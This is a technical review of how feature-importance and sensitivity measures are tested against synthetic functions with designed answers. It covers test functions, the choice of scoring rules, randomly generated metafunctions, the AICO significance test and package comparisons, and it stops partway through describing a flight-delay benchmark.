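The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each factor is V-shaped, with its lowest point at xᵢ = 0.5 and an average of 1. A larger weight aᵢ gives xᵢ less influence. The factor varies between 0 and 2 when aᵢ = 0, but only between 0.99 and 1.01 when aᵢ = 99.

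The variance of a factor is Vᵢ = 1/(3(1 + aᵢ)²). If we hold xᵢ fixed and average over the other inputs, their factors become 1 and only the factor of xᵢ remains, so Vᵢ is also the first-order part. The mean of a squared factor is 1 + Vᵢ, which gives

output variance = (1 + V₁)(1 + V₂) … (1 + V_d) − 1.

The total part of xᵢ is Vᵢ multiplied by 1 + Vⱼ for every other input j.

Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use eight inputs with these weights:

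| Input | Weight | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.716 | 0.787 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.179 | 0.242 |
| x₃ | 4.5 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| x₄ | 9 | 0.0072 | 0.0105 |
| x₅ to x₈, each | 99 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |

Interactions account for 7% of the variance here. If we set all eight weights to zero, every input has a first-order index of 0.037 and a total index of 0.278, and interactions account for 70%. The g-function can therefore be nearly additive or mostly interactive. Both indices rank the inputs in the same order whatever the weights, as they do for the Friedman function.

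The V shape also makes the Pearson correlation between each input and the output zero. On a linear function with independent inputs, correlation is nearly unbeatable. Someone who wants to report a large improvement over correlation can therefore do so by choosing a symmetric function.

### Inputs, noise and sample size

With independent inputs, a comparison mainly tests how well measures detect and estimate influence. Correlated inputs also test how the measures handle extrapolation and shared information, but then we have to decide which definition of influence counts as correct. The shape of the input distribution also matters. Puy and colleagues found that even the most accurate estimators of the total index did noticeably worse when the inputs were strongly skewed.

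Irrelevant inputs test for false positives, and the test gets harder as we add more of them. With 200 cases and five irrelevant inputs, the largest correlation between any of them and the output is typically about 0.11 by chance. With 95 irrelevant inputs, it is about 0.19. An input with a weak but real effect can easily have a smaller correlation than that. Simon Fraser University's *Screening Test Problems*, an online library of test functions, includes one with no signal, so any input a method selects is a false positive. Irrelevant inputs are a harder test when they are correlated with relevant ones.

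Adding noise to the output tests whether a measure still works when much of the variation is unexplained. The noise also lowers every index if we divide by the variance of the noisy output, as it did for the Friedman function. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* avoids this by dividing by the variance of the fitted model's predictions, which estimates the variance of the noise-free function.

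Testing several sample sizes can show why a measure scores badly. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but an error remains if the measure estimates a different quantity from the one in the designed answer. Lo Piano and colleagues' adjusted ersatz is an example. A scatterplot of an input against the ranked output is divided into a grid, isolated gaps are filled, and the measure is the share of cells still empty. On one test function, its agreement with the total-index ranking fell from about 0.9 in small samples to 0.66 in larger ones. Its ranking was approaching that of Borgonovo's distribution-based measure, which differs from the total-index ranking for that function.

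### Using the formula or a fitted model

If we apply a measure directly to the formula, any error comes from the measure or from sampling. A fitted model adds its own error. Suppose we take the total part of x₁ in the Ishigami function, 7.72, as the correct score. The variance of partial dependence, computed on the formula, is 4.35, which is 3.37 too low because partial dependence averages out interactions. If we instead fit a model that pulls every prediction 20% towards the mean, the model's error lowers the score by a further 1.57, to 2.78. If we saw only the 2.78, we couldn't tell how much of the shortfall came from the measure and how much from the model.

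The model's error and the measure's error can also cancel. Permutation importance on the formula is 15.44, twice the total part. On a model that pulls predictions halfway to the mean, it is 7.72, which exactly matches the designed answer even though the model is poor and the measure still includes the factor of two.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error more finely for partial dependence and ALE curves. They compare each curve with the one for the true function and separate four components:

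- Model bias is the average error of models trained on different samples.
- Model variance is the variation among these models.
- Estimation bias is the average error from computing the curve on a limited set of cases, such as the training data.
- Estimation variance is the variation from one such set of cases to another.

To estimate the variances, they train the model many times on new data and compute several curves for each model. For partial dependence, the estimation variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases. It is zero for a centred curve if the input has no interactions in the model, because the input's ICE curves then all have the same shape. In their simulations, computing the curves on training data instead of held-out data added negligible bias, and the larger number of training cases mattered more than this bias.

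The model can be the main source of error even with plenty of data. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that bias made up most of the error in the partial dependence curves in an example with 50,000 cases. It also reports that curves for less important inputs were further from the truth. A test on fitted models is therefore likely to be less reliable for weak inputs than for strong ones, whichever measure we use.

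Not every measure can be applied directly to the true function. Raskutti and colleagues did this for permutation importance and partial dependence, but LOCO requires training, so they computed it with boosted trees. With 500 cases, LOCO missed the inputs in the product and parity functions because the trees hadn't learned the interactions. With perfect models, LOCO would have given all of these inputs positive scores. The comparison therefore penalized LOCO for model error that didn't affect permutation importance.

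Another solution is to fit a model whose structure lets us work out the correct explanation exactly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, trained neural networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks, each using only some of the inputs. This let them compare explanations with the actual contributions inside the fitted model. The method also works on real data, because the correct answer comes from the model instead of the process that produced the data.

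### Repeats and the evaluation budget

Which parts of an experiment we repeat depends on how far we want to generalise its results. *xplainfi* distinguishes the importance of an input to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and to the process that generates the data. More shuffles or test cases can make the first estimate more precise, but the second requires training models on new samples. Drawing more samples from the Ishigami function does not show whether the results hold for other functions.

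The number of repeats also limits how small a difference we can detect. Raskutti and colleagues generated seven datasets for each function and sample size, while Lo Piano and colleagues used 100 samples for most functions. If two measures are equally good, one of them will score better in at least six of seven repeats by chance about one time in eight.

In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of function evaluations. With nine inputs and 1,000 evaluations, the estimator of total indices based on the squared differences described earlier can use a base sample of 100 points. Another estimator that Puy and colleagues tested exchanges columns in both directions, which takes twice as many evaluations per base point, so its base sample is limited to 50. Methods that work from a single ordinary sample, such as the adjusted ersatz, can use all 1,000 points for every input.

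Average scores can be misleading when a method fails to return an answer for some functions. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, LIME appeared to improve as the number of inputs grew. But it had failed on many of the formulas, and the larger ones it could explain were simpler, so its average left out the hardest cases.

### Scoring the results

We can compare scoring rules by applying them to one known result. Suppose a measure returns the exact total indices of the Ishigami function, which are 0.558, 0.442 and 0.244 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, but the test counts the first-order indices, 0.314, 0.442 and 0, as correct. The test then treats x₃ as irrelevant, although the measure gives it 0.244.

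| Score | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | average distance from the correct indices | 0.16 |
| Spearman correlation | correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0.5 |
| Kendall correlation | share of pairs in the correct order minus share in the wrong order | 0.33 |
| Savage correlation | correlation of rank scores that give most weight to the top places | 0.14 |
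| Recovery of the top input | whether the measure puts the correct input first | no |
| Recovery of the top two | how many of the correct top two it finds | 2 of 2 |
| Separation | share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in which the relevant input scores higher | 100% |
| Share given to irrelevant inputs | their absolute scores divided by the sum of all absolute scores | 20% |

The measure's results range from perfect to poor even though it made no estimation error. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), sum to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(3 × 8) = 0.5. A random ordering of three inputs would score at least 0.5 half the time, so rank correlations are hard to interpret on a function with so few inputs.

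The Savage correlation is lower because it gives more weight to the top ranks, and the measure swapped first and second place. With three inputs, first, second and third place receive scores of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the measure had swapped second and third place instead, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but the Savage correlation would be 0.79. On the Ishigami function, Lo Piano and colleagues found that their estimates of Shapley effects had a Savage correlation of 0.14 with the total-index ranking and 1 with the ranking of Borgonovo's measure. Total-index estimates from a polynomial surrogate had a correlation of 1 with the total-index ranking and 0.14 with the ranking of Borgonovo's measure.

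Absolute error makes sense only if the measure and the designed answer use the same scale. It would penalise permutation importance for its factor of two, even if the ranking were perfect. The choice of scale also matters when the designer takes the correct answer from a formula's coefficients. In an example from RDocumentation's *Importance*, a manual page for the R package rminer, two identical sine terms have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the theoretical answer is given as 70% and 30%. The package's measure, which uses the average absolute change in the output, returned 72.3% and 27.7% when applied directly to the formula. If the inputs are independent and have the same distribution, their shares of the variance are 84% and 16%, so an exact variance-based measure would look much less accurate.

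Rank correlation ignores the scale of the indices but treats swapping two inputs with almost equal influence like any other mistake. It is undefined when the correct indices are all equal, as they are for the g-function with equal weights.

To judge separation, many comparisons set a threshold and count irrelevant inputs above it and relevant inputs below it as errors. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.01, the g-function's x₄ counts as relevant by only 0.0005, so a tiny estimation error can misclassify it. A fixed threshold also penalises measures that aren't zero for irrelevant inputs. The adjusted ersatz averages 0.054 for an independent input in a random sample of 512 cases, so a threshold of 0.01 flags almost every input. The table reports the share of correctly ordered pairs, which needs no threshold.

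Raskutti and colleagues score measures by the share of importance given to irrelevant inputs. They calculate this share separately for each notion of irrelevance, using the same importance scores each time. With 12 irrelevant inputs out of 18, a measure that scored every input equally would have a share of 67%. A low share doesn't prove that a measure found all the relevant inputs, because a measure that gave all the importance to one relevant input would have a share of 0%. The share is undefined if a measure gives every input a score of zero.

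Chance also inflates this share, because positive and negative errors can't cancel once we take absolute values. For example, suppose the output is a noise-free sum of six independent, normally distributed inputs with equal coefficients, and twelve other inputs are irrelevant. With absolute correlation as the measure, the irrelevant inputs receive about 36% of the total with 50 cases, 15% with 500 and 5% with 5,000. Squaring the correlations reduces the 50-case share to about 19% without changing the ranking. Shares are therefore comparable only between measures on similar scales.

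Scores for single predictions raise the same issue. Carmichael and Scheirer compared explanations with the true contributions using Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the contributions, and cosine distance, which depends only on their proportions. If the true contributions are 2 and 1, an explanation of 4 and 2 has a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 2.24. An explanation of 2 and 0 has a worse cosine distance (0.11) but a better Euclidean distance (1.00). In their tests, whether LIME or a related method, MAPLE, ranked higher depended on which distance was used.

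### Drawing the functions at random

A comparison on a few hand-picked functions may favour a method that happens to suit them. Becker (2020) therefore proposed the metafunction, a procedure that generates test functions at random. Puy and colleagues extended it as follows:

1. Draw the number of inputs, from 3 to 100, and their distributions.
2. Give each input a randomly chosen shape from a list of ten, including linear, quadratic, cubic, periodic, discontinuous and no effect.
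3. Multiply the shapes of 30% to 50% of all pairs of inputs, and of 10% to 30% of all triples, to create interactions.
4. Draw a coefficient for every term, usually from a narrow normal distribution but 30% of the time from a much wider one, so that a few terms dominate.
5. Add up all the terms.

One study compared eight estimators of the total index in 18,432 simulations, which also varied the sampling method, the number of evaluations and the ranking score. Four estimators, including the one based on squared differences, had a median rank correlation of about 0.9 with the reference ranking. Three others had medians of about 0.35, and the last had a median of about 0.2. Almost all the estimators ranked the inputs reasonably well when there were ten or fewer, so a test on only the Ishigami function, which has three inputs, might not have revealed this gap.

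Puy and colleagues then ran a sensitivity analysis on the comparison itself. For three of the four leading estimators, the form of the function and its input distributions explained about 20% of the variance in ranking accuracy. Across the eight estimators, the choice between Kendall and Savage correlation explained 20% to 30%. Scoring by absolute error instead changed the order of the estimators. An estimator by Razavi and Gupta was among the best at ranking inputs but among the worst at estimating the indices, because it tended to overestimate all of them.

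Becker's comparison covered ten methods, with up to 100 inputs and 1,000 evaluations. Sampling-based estimators did better than surrogates on average, but surrogates became competitive at about 10 to 20 evaluations per input. Becker found the squared-difference estimator better at ranking than another leading estimator, while Puy and colleagues, who varied more of the design, found no significant difference between the two.

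Lo Piano and colleagues show how often the best method changes from one function to another. They drew 512 functions with 3 to 15 inputs. The polynomial surrogate had the best median Savage correlation with the total-index ranking, 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the adjusted ersatz, but the adjusted ersatz gave the better ranking for 18% to 20% of the functions. A comparison on only one function could therefore have picked the method that does worse on average.

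The reversal is more extreme on one of the fixed functions, the g-function with eight equal weights. The surrogate's average error there was 0.130, because polynomials approximate the function's sharp corners poorly. PAWN, a measure that compares output distributions, had an error of 0.026. This close match is probably a coincidence, because PAWN doesn't estimate the total index and was far less accurate than the surrogate on the other functions.

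We can rarely work out the indices of random functions by hand, so Puy and colleagues estimated the reference values from a larger sample. They used the squared-difference estimator, which was also one of the eight being compared. The results also depend on which functions the generator tends to produce. In 1,000 draws from their version, main effects typically accounted for about 80% of the variance, and only about 10% to 20% of the inputs had a total index above 0.05. A measure that can't detect pure interactions may therefore do well on average, so testing that ability still requires functions designed for it, such as parity.

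## Which measures recover the designed answer?

Almost any measure recovers the designed answer when the function is linear and its inputs are independent. Measures disagree when the function contains symmetric curves or interactions, or when several inputs carry the same information. A measure can then be right under one definition of influence and wrong under another.

### Ten mechanisms graded under five definitions

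Raskutti and colleagues tested this in 2026 with ten mechanisms of 18 inputs each. In each mechanism, six inputs have a designed role, and the other twelve are independent, normally distributed and irrelevant in every sense. The last column of the table shows which of the six also count as irrelevant under the marginal, conditional, risk-based, functional and causal notions described earlier.

| Mechanism | Expected output | Designed inputs that count as irrelevant |
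|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4(x₁ + … + x₆) | none |
| Quadratic | 3 × the sum of xⱼ² − 1 | none |
| Products | 3(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆) | none |
| Parity | −3 × the sum of sign(x₁)sign(x₂) and the same term for the other two pairs | all six (marginal) |
| Proxies | 3(x₁ + x₃ + x₅), where x₂, x₄ and x₆ are noisy copies | the copies (all notions except marginal) |
| Hidden causes | 3 × the sum of six unobserved variables, of which the inputs are noisy readings | all six (causal) |
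| Chains | 2.12(x₃ + x₆), where x₁ → x₂ → x₃ and x₄ → x₅ → x₆ | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅ (conditional, risk-based, functional) |
| Near-duplicates | 1.5(x₁ + … + x₆), where x₂, x₄ and x₆ are noisy copies | the copies (conditional, risk-based, causal) |
| Squared proxies | 3 × the sum of x₁² − 1/3 and the same term for x₃ and x₅, where x₂, x₄ and x₆ are noisy copies of the squares | the copies (conditional, functional, causal) |
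| Changing spread | 3(x₁ + x₃ + x₅), where x₂, x₄ and x₆ change only the amount of noise | x₂, x₄, x₆ (risk-based, functional) |

Raskutti and colleagues drew seven datasets of each size (50, 500 and 5,000 cases) from every mechanism and applied eleven measures. They applied measures directly to the generating function where possible. For measures that compare trained models, they used boosted trees, or linear models for the squared proxies. They scored each measure separately under each notion, by the share of importance it gave to irrelevant inputs.

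For the proxy mechanism, the share of the total counted as error depends strongly on the notion of influence. Suppose there are 500 cases, the output has no noise, and the copying errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation with the output is then about 0.577 for each used input, 0.574 for each proxy, and 0.036 by chance for each of the twelve irrelevant inputs. Under the marginal notion, only the irrelevant inputs count as errors, and they receive 11% of the total. Counting the proxies as errors too, as the functional notion does, raises the share to 55%.

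The share can't separate the measures when all 18 inputs are irrelevant, as they are for parity under the marginal notion and for hidden causes under the causal notion. Raskutti and colleagues leave out these two combinations. They show the remaining shares as heat maps and describe the patterns, which were similar with 500 and 5,000 cases.

### Why each measure failed

Correlation failed on the quadratic, product and parity mechanisms, where every input has a correlation of zero with the output. On the quadratic mechanism without noise, we expect the twelve irrelevant inputs to receive about 61% of the total importance, close to the 67% they would receive if all inputs scored equally. Besides the proxies, correlation gave importance to the earlier links of the chains, which is correct only under the marginal and causal notions.

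The size of the lasso's coefficients also did poorly as a measure on nonlinear functions. The lasso gave the proxies no importance, because it tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs, and on this mechanism it did better than LOCO, SAGE and MinShap under every notion. On the squared proxies, x₁ has no linear relationship with its own square, so a linear model can't use it and the lasso gave importance to x₂ instead. This choice is wrong under the conditional notion but correct under the risk-based one, which here considers only linear models.

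Knockoffs are artificial inputs that imitate the correlations among the real inputs but add no information about the output. A real input counts as important only if it scores higher than its knockoff. This method behaved much like the lasso but gave less importance to irrelevant inputs on the quadratic, product and parity mechanisms. It also gave the proxies scores near zero and separated them more clearly from the used inputs as the sample grew.

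The generalised covariance measure subtracts what the other inputs predict from both an input and the output, then calculates the covariance of the two residuals. On the quadratic mechanism, the other inputs predict nothing about x₁, so the measure reduces to the covariance of x₁ with x₁² − 1. This covariance is zero, so the measure misses the effect, as Pearson's coefficient does.

LOCO found the quadratic effects but missed the products and parity, because the boosted trees hadn't learned the interactions. With perfect models, each of the six inputs would have a LOCO value of 9 on both mechanisms, a third of the noise-free output variance of 27. On the near-duplicates, LOCO gave little importance to any of the six inputs, since the model can use a removed input's partner instead. Estimation errors gave the twelve irrelevant inputs scores of a similar size, so LOCO did badly even under the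 marginal and functional notions.

Mean decrease in impurity adds up how much a tree's splits on an input reduce the tree's error. Its results were similar to LOCO's, except that it gave the near-duplicates high importance.

SAGE did worse than every other measure on the chains because it gives credit to the earlier links. In the chain example above, it gave the first two links 39% of the credit, and their share would approach two thirds as the noise in the steps decreased. Crediting the earlier links is an error under the conditional, risk-based and functional notions, but not under the causal one.

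MinShap used the same subsets as SAGE and gave the earlier links no importance. But it discarded every input on the product and parity mechanisms. It also scored every input zero on the proxy mechanism, for a different reason. With copying errors of 0.1, learning x₁ when we already know x₂ adds only 0.09 to an explained variance of up to 27. Taking the smallest of many noisy estimates pushes such a small value down to zero.

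Permutation importance, integrated gradients and the variance of partial dependence identified the same inputs as relevant on every mechanism. Integrated gradients adds up a function's slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the case. All three measures did well on the quadratic, product, parity and squared-proxy mechanisms. On the near-duplicates, they gave the copies high importance, which is correct only under the marginal and functional notions.

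A measure can also fail without its share rising. On the changing-spread mechanism, for example, a measure based only on the expected output assigns no influence to the three inputs that affect the spread. These inputs are relevant under the conditional notion, so the measure has missed them.

### Two weak points in the design

Two of these results need more caution. Raskutti and colleagues discuss neither problem, so the explanations here are our own reading of their formulas.

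Raskutti and colleagues use a product of two independent, mean-zero inputs to show that a partial dependence curve can be flat even though the function uses the input. Yet they report that partial dependence did well on the product mechanism. This is probably because they scored shares of influence rather than magnitudes.

In a finite sample, the average of x₂ is never exactly zero, so the partial dependence curve of x₁ is a line with a very small slope. With 500 cases, the expected variance of this curve is about 9/500, or 0.018, compared with an output variance of 27. The twelve irrelevant inputs don't appear in the generating function, so their curves are exactly flat, and the six designed inputs receive 100% of a negligible total. With 5,000 cases, the total would be ten times smaller, but the designed inputs' share would still be 100%. In a fitted model, even slight spurious effects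 of the irrelevant inputs could outweigh this total.

The other problem is the labelling of the near-duplicates. In this mechanism, x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise, and both have a coefficient of 1.5. The noise in x₂ therefore enters the output, and x₂ still adds a little information once x₁ is known. If the noise has standard deviation δ, the exact LOCO values are

x₁: 2.25δ²/(1 + δ²)  and  x₂: 2.25δ².

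The values for x₁ and x₂ are both close to zero when δ is small, but x₂, which the design labels irrelevant, has the slightly larger value. Both inputs are therefore only approximately irrelevant in the conditional and risk-based senses, although the design counts x₁ as relevant. Calling x₂ causally irrelevant is harder to defend, because under the formula, raising x₂ by one unit while holding the other inputs fixed raises the expected output by 1.5, however small δ is.

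### Testing whether an input matters at all

Importance scores alone don't show which inputs do better than chance. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, proposed a significance test that works with any trained model:

1. Compute the model's squared error for each test case.
2. Replace the input of interest with a fixed value, such as its mean in the training data, and leave the other inputs unchanged.
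3. Compute the errors again.
4. Count the cases in which the real value gave the smaller error.
5. Call the input relevant if this count is higher than we would expect from tossing a fair coin for each case.

They tested it on a function with 19 inputs, of which the first twelve are relevant:

3 + 4x₁ + x₁x₂ + 3x₃² + 2x₄x₅ + 6x₆ + 2 sin x₇ + exp(x₈) + 5x₉ + 3x₁₀ + 4x₁₁ + 5x₁₂ + noise.

The correlation between x₁ and x₆ is 0.85, x₉ is binary and depends partly on x₂, and x₁₀ is a count. In each of ten repetitions, Giesecke and colleagues trained a neural network on a million cases and tested it on another 500,000. The network explained more than 99% of the variance.

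AICO was compared with a LOCO test, two versions of knockoffs, and two tests that replace an input's values with draws conditional on the other inputs: the conditional permutation test and the holdout randomization test. Each method tested twelve relevant and seven irrelevant inputs in each of ten repetitions, making 120 decisions about relevant inputs and 70 about irrelevant ones. The table totals the results at the 5% level.

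| Method | Relevant inputs found (of 120) | Irrelevant inputs flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| AICO | 120 | 0 |
| LOCO test | 120 | 2 |
| Holdout randomization test | 120 | 4 |
| Conditional permutation test | 120 | 11 |
| Knockoffs, neural network | 115 | 8 |
| Knockoffs, normal distribution | 120 | 21 |

A test with an exact 5% error rate would flag 3.5 of the 70 irrelevant cases on average, so the LOCO and holdout tests performed about as intended. AICO flagged none, probably because it is conservative when a model has fitted a little noise. When that happens, using the real value of an irrelevant input tends to make predictions slightly worse, so it improves them slightly less than half the time. In the one repetition that Giesecke and colleagues report in detail, the p-values of the irrelevant inputs were all above 0.8.

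AICO still found all twelve relevant inputs in every repetition with 500 test cases. With 100 test cases, it found 115 of 120 relevant inputs across all repetitions and wrongly flagged 5 of 70 irrelevant ones. The network was trained on a million cases, so these results don't show that the method works when data is scarce overall.

Plain correlation would also do fairly well on this function. The population correlation is zero for x₃, x₄ and x₅ but not for the other nine relevant inputs. The weakest of those nine correlations, 0.04 for x₈, would be easy to detect with 500,000 cases. A correlation test would detect x₂ only through x₉, which depends on x₂, and not through the product x₁x₂. AICO's main advantage over correlation here is therefore that it detects one quadratic effect and one product.

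AICO detects the product x₄x₅ because it masks one input and leaves the others at their real values. Giesecke and colleagues also describe a version that sets all inputs to their means and then restores one. This version can't detect a pure product, because restoring either x₄ or x₅ leaves the other at its mean of zero, so x₄x₅ stays at zero. The first version corresponds to the in-context effect described earlier, and the second to the standalone effect.

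The test also depends on the median change in error, so it can miss an input that matters only occasionally. If an input affects the output in only 10% of cases, masking it in a perfect model would leave the error unchanged in the other 90%. The median change would then be zero, and AICO would classify the input as irrelevant. The synthetic function doesn't test this because every relevant input affects almost every case.

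Giesecke and colleagues also rank inputs by the median change in error, although they say there is no correct ranking to compare against. In the repetition they report in detail, the binary x₉ came first with 24.99, followed by x₆ with 15.79. x₉ came first largely because of the masking rule. Since x₉ has no typical middle value, they replaced each value with its opposite, which always moves the prediction by about 5 and so adds about 25 to the squared error. The variance of the term 5x₉ is only 6.25, compared with 41.7 for 5x₁₂, yet x₁₂ ranked fourth with 12.90.

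AICO's scores and ranking were stable across the ten repetitions. SHAP rankings changed considerably between repetitions and differed between two implementations, KernelSHAP and a version for neural networks. AICO was more than a thousand times faster than permutation importance. But a single shuffle needs the same number of predictions as a single mask, so most of this gap probably comes from the number of shuffles and from differences between the programs.

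The results changed when Giesecke and colleagues used the same formula to generate a yes-or-no outcome. AICO again found every relevant input but flagged 4 of the 70 irrelevant cases, while the LOCO test flagged 33. LOCO compares two separately trained networks, which always differ a little, and with 500,000 test observations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

### Do different packages give the same scores?

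A measure can also miss the designed answer because of how a package implements it. *xplainfi* benchmarks five packages (xplainfi, fippy, iml, vip and sage), although not every package offers every measure. The synthetic function was y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise. Of the two unused inputs, x₂ had a correlation of 0.25 or 0.75 with x₁, and x₄ was independent. The benchmark used 5,000 cases, two thirds of them for training, and 25 repetitions. It included four kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks.

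All the packages except vip gave almost identical relative scores for permutation importance and conditional permutation importance. vip ranked the inputs in the same order, and its relative scores probably differed because it reports the rise in root mean squared error. For a perfect model, the rise in mean squared error is 8 for x₁ and 2 for x₃, so x₃ scores a quarter as much as x₁. Taking square roots before computing the rise would increase this ratio to about half. The packages also agreed closely on SAGE values, although those from the sage package varied slightly more.

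The packages agreed less well on real bicycle rental data. xplainfi and fippy gave different conditional permutation importance and conditional SAGE scores to the year and to whether a day was a working day. Both drew replacement values from a normal distribution, which doesn't suit inputs with only two values, and they probably did so in slightly different ways. The sage package's marginal SAGE scores also differed from those of the other packages, and the paper gives no reason.

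The same paper includes worked examples in which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and we can compare the results with exact values. A random forest gave permutation importances of 6.67 for x₁ and 1.82 for x₃, where the exact values are 8 and 2. The unused x₂ scored 0.15. With knockoffs as the replacement values, the conditional scores were 3.06 for x₁, 1.87 for x₃ and 0.004 for x₂, where the exact values are 2.88, 2 and 0.

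In one of the examples, a LOCO test gave a clear false positive for the irrelevant x₄, with an importance of only 0.004 but an adjusted p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³. A likely cause is the forest program's default setting, which makes two inputs available at each split when there are four in total, but only one when there are three. Removing any input, even a useless one, would then make the forest slightly worse.

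### Earlier tests on additive formulas

Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*, compared measures based on slopes with several others. Each of their functions was a sum of ten terms of the same shape, with coefficients from 1 to 10, so the coefficients gave the correct ranking of the inputs. They drew 200 cases from a distribution with many extreme values and repeated this 500 times for each of six shapes.

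Their own measure, R-sens, uses the slope of the model's predictions but gives less weight to places where the model is uncertain. It needs a model that returns a probability distribution for each prediction, so it isn't fully model-agnostic. The table shows how much each measure's ranking error exceeded that of R-sens when all measures used the true function. Negative values mean a smaller error than that of R-sens. The values are probably totals over the ten inputs, because an average error in ten ranks can't exceed 5.

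| Shape of each term | Average absolute slope | Absolute value of average slope | Shapley values | Partial dependence | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| x³ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 15.8 |
| x + cos(3x) | −0.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| sin(3x) | 0.0 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| x exp(−x) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −16.5 | 5.6 |
| exp(−x²) | 0.0 | 20.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

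Averaging slopes before taking the absolute value fails on sin(3x) and exp(−x²) because positive and negative slopes cancel. The original version of Morris's method has the same problem.

The design of the linear case favours measures based on slopes. Each term's slope equals its coefficient, so these measures reproduce the designed ranking exactly. Permutation importance also depends on how widely each input varies in the sample, which differs a lot between inputs because there are so many extreme values. Its ranking may therefore differ from the designed one, and count as wrong, even if it describes the 200 cases correctly.

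Paananen and colleagues also distorted the function far from the centre of the data, where a real model would be least certain. With this distortion, the ranking errors of Shapley values, partial dependence and permutation importance on the linear function exceeded that of R-sens by 20 to 22, while the error of the average absolute slope exceeded it by only 2.6. This test suits R-sens particularly well, because the assumed uncertainty was largest where the function was wrong.

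A further test used a function with three equally strong products of two inputs, and two interaction measures scored them unequally even as the sample grew. The H-statistic gave too much weight to the pair whose inputs had no main effects. It divides the size of the interaction by the size of the pair's whole joint effect, so it is largest when the joint effect is all interaction. A measure based on partial dependence gave too much weight to the pair in which both inputs had main effects.

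In 2023, Carmichael and Scheirer tested methods for explaining single predictions on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. The formulas varied in their number of inputs, unused inputs, nonlinear terms and interactions. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, ahead of LIME, MAPLE, partial dependence and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between inputs. All five did worse as formulas gained inputs and interactions.

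An explanation that gives one number per input can't match an interaction term directly, so Carmichael and Scheirer grouped terms that share inputs and compared only each group's total. With x₁x₂ + x₃², for example, they would compare the combined contribution of x₁ and x₂ with the value of x₁x₂.

This grouping gives SHAP an advantage. The Shapley values of the inputs in a group add up exactly to that group's contribution, measured from its average. Carmichael and Scheirer adjust for that average, so exact SHAP values with marginal sampling would have no error on any of these formulas, however strong the interactions. SHAP's errors must therefore come from approximations in the calculation, and the test can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly between its inputs. For example, all the terms in one of the paper's formulas, x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, belong to one group,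 so the comparison checks only the combined contribution of x₁ and x₄.

SHAP also did best on additive models trained on real data, where the models' own terms served as the correct answer. For one such model of Boston house prices, the average cosine distance from the correct contributions was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.111 for SHAPR, 0.340 for partial dependence, 0.652 for MAPLE and 0.709 for LIME.

### Results by type of function

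The next table shows which measures succeed with a perfect model and unlimited data, assuming SAGE uses conditional sampling or retrains the model for each subset. For the proxies, near-duplicates and chains, it gives two definitions of success. An asterisk means that Raskutti and colleagues got a different result in their simulations, for the reasons given above.

| Function | Success means that … | Correlation | Partial dependence | Permutation importance | LOCO | SAGE | MinShap |
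|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, independent inputs | all used inputs score above zero | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetric quadratic | all used inputs score above zero | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pure products or parity | all used inputs score above zero | no | no* | yes | yes* | yes | no |
| Unused proxies | only the used inputs score above zero (functional) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes* |
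| Unused proxies | the proxies score above zero too (marginal) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Near-duplicates, both used | both score well above zero (functional) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Near-duplicates, both used | both score near zero, since either can replace the other (conditional) | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chains | the earlier links score zero (conditional) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
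| Chains | the earlier links score above zero (causal) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

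## How far does a good result on synthetic functions carry over to real models?

The success table in the last section assumes perfect models and unlimited data. Someone who applies a measure to a model trained on real data has neither, and often hasn't settled on a definition of influence.

### Circular answers

Whether a measure ranks the inputs of a synthetic function correctly can depend on how the test defines influence. Suppose f = x₁ + 0.2 sin(10πx₂), with independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. The average absolute slope is 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, but the variance is 0.083 for the first term and 0.020 for the second. Slopes therefore rank x₂ first and variance ranks x₁ first, so every exact measure of one kind gets the ranking wrong when the test defines influence by the other.

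A comparison is circular when its designed answer comes from a method much like those it compares. Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, built a benchmark at Mälardalen University from records of European flights, with take-off delay as the output:

1. They grouped the flights into six clusters.
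2. They picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 altered copies of each, changing only the continuous inputs. This gave 180,000 cases.
3. They gave each case a random delay from within its cluster's range.
4. They trained boosted trees on these cases and took the trees' own global importance score for each input.
5. They predicted each delay from the three most similar cases, using the importance scores as weights in the similarity measure.
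6. They multiplied each input's value by its importance score and rescaled the products to add up to the prediction. These were the reference contributions.

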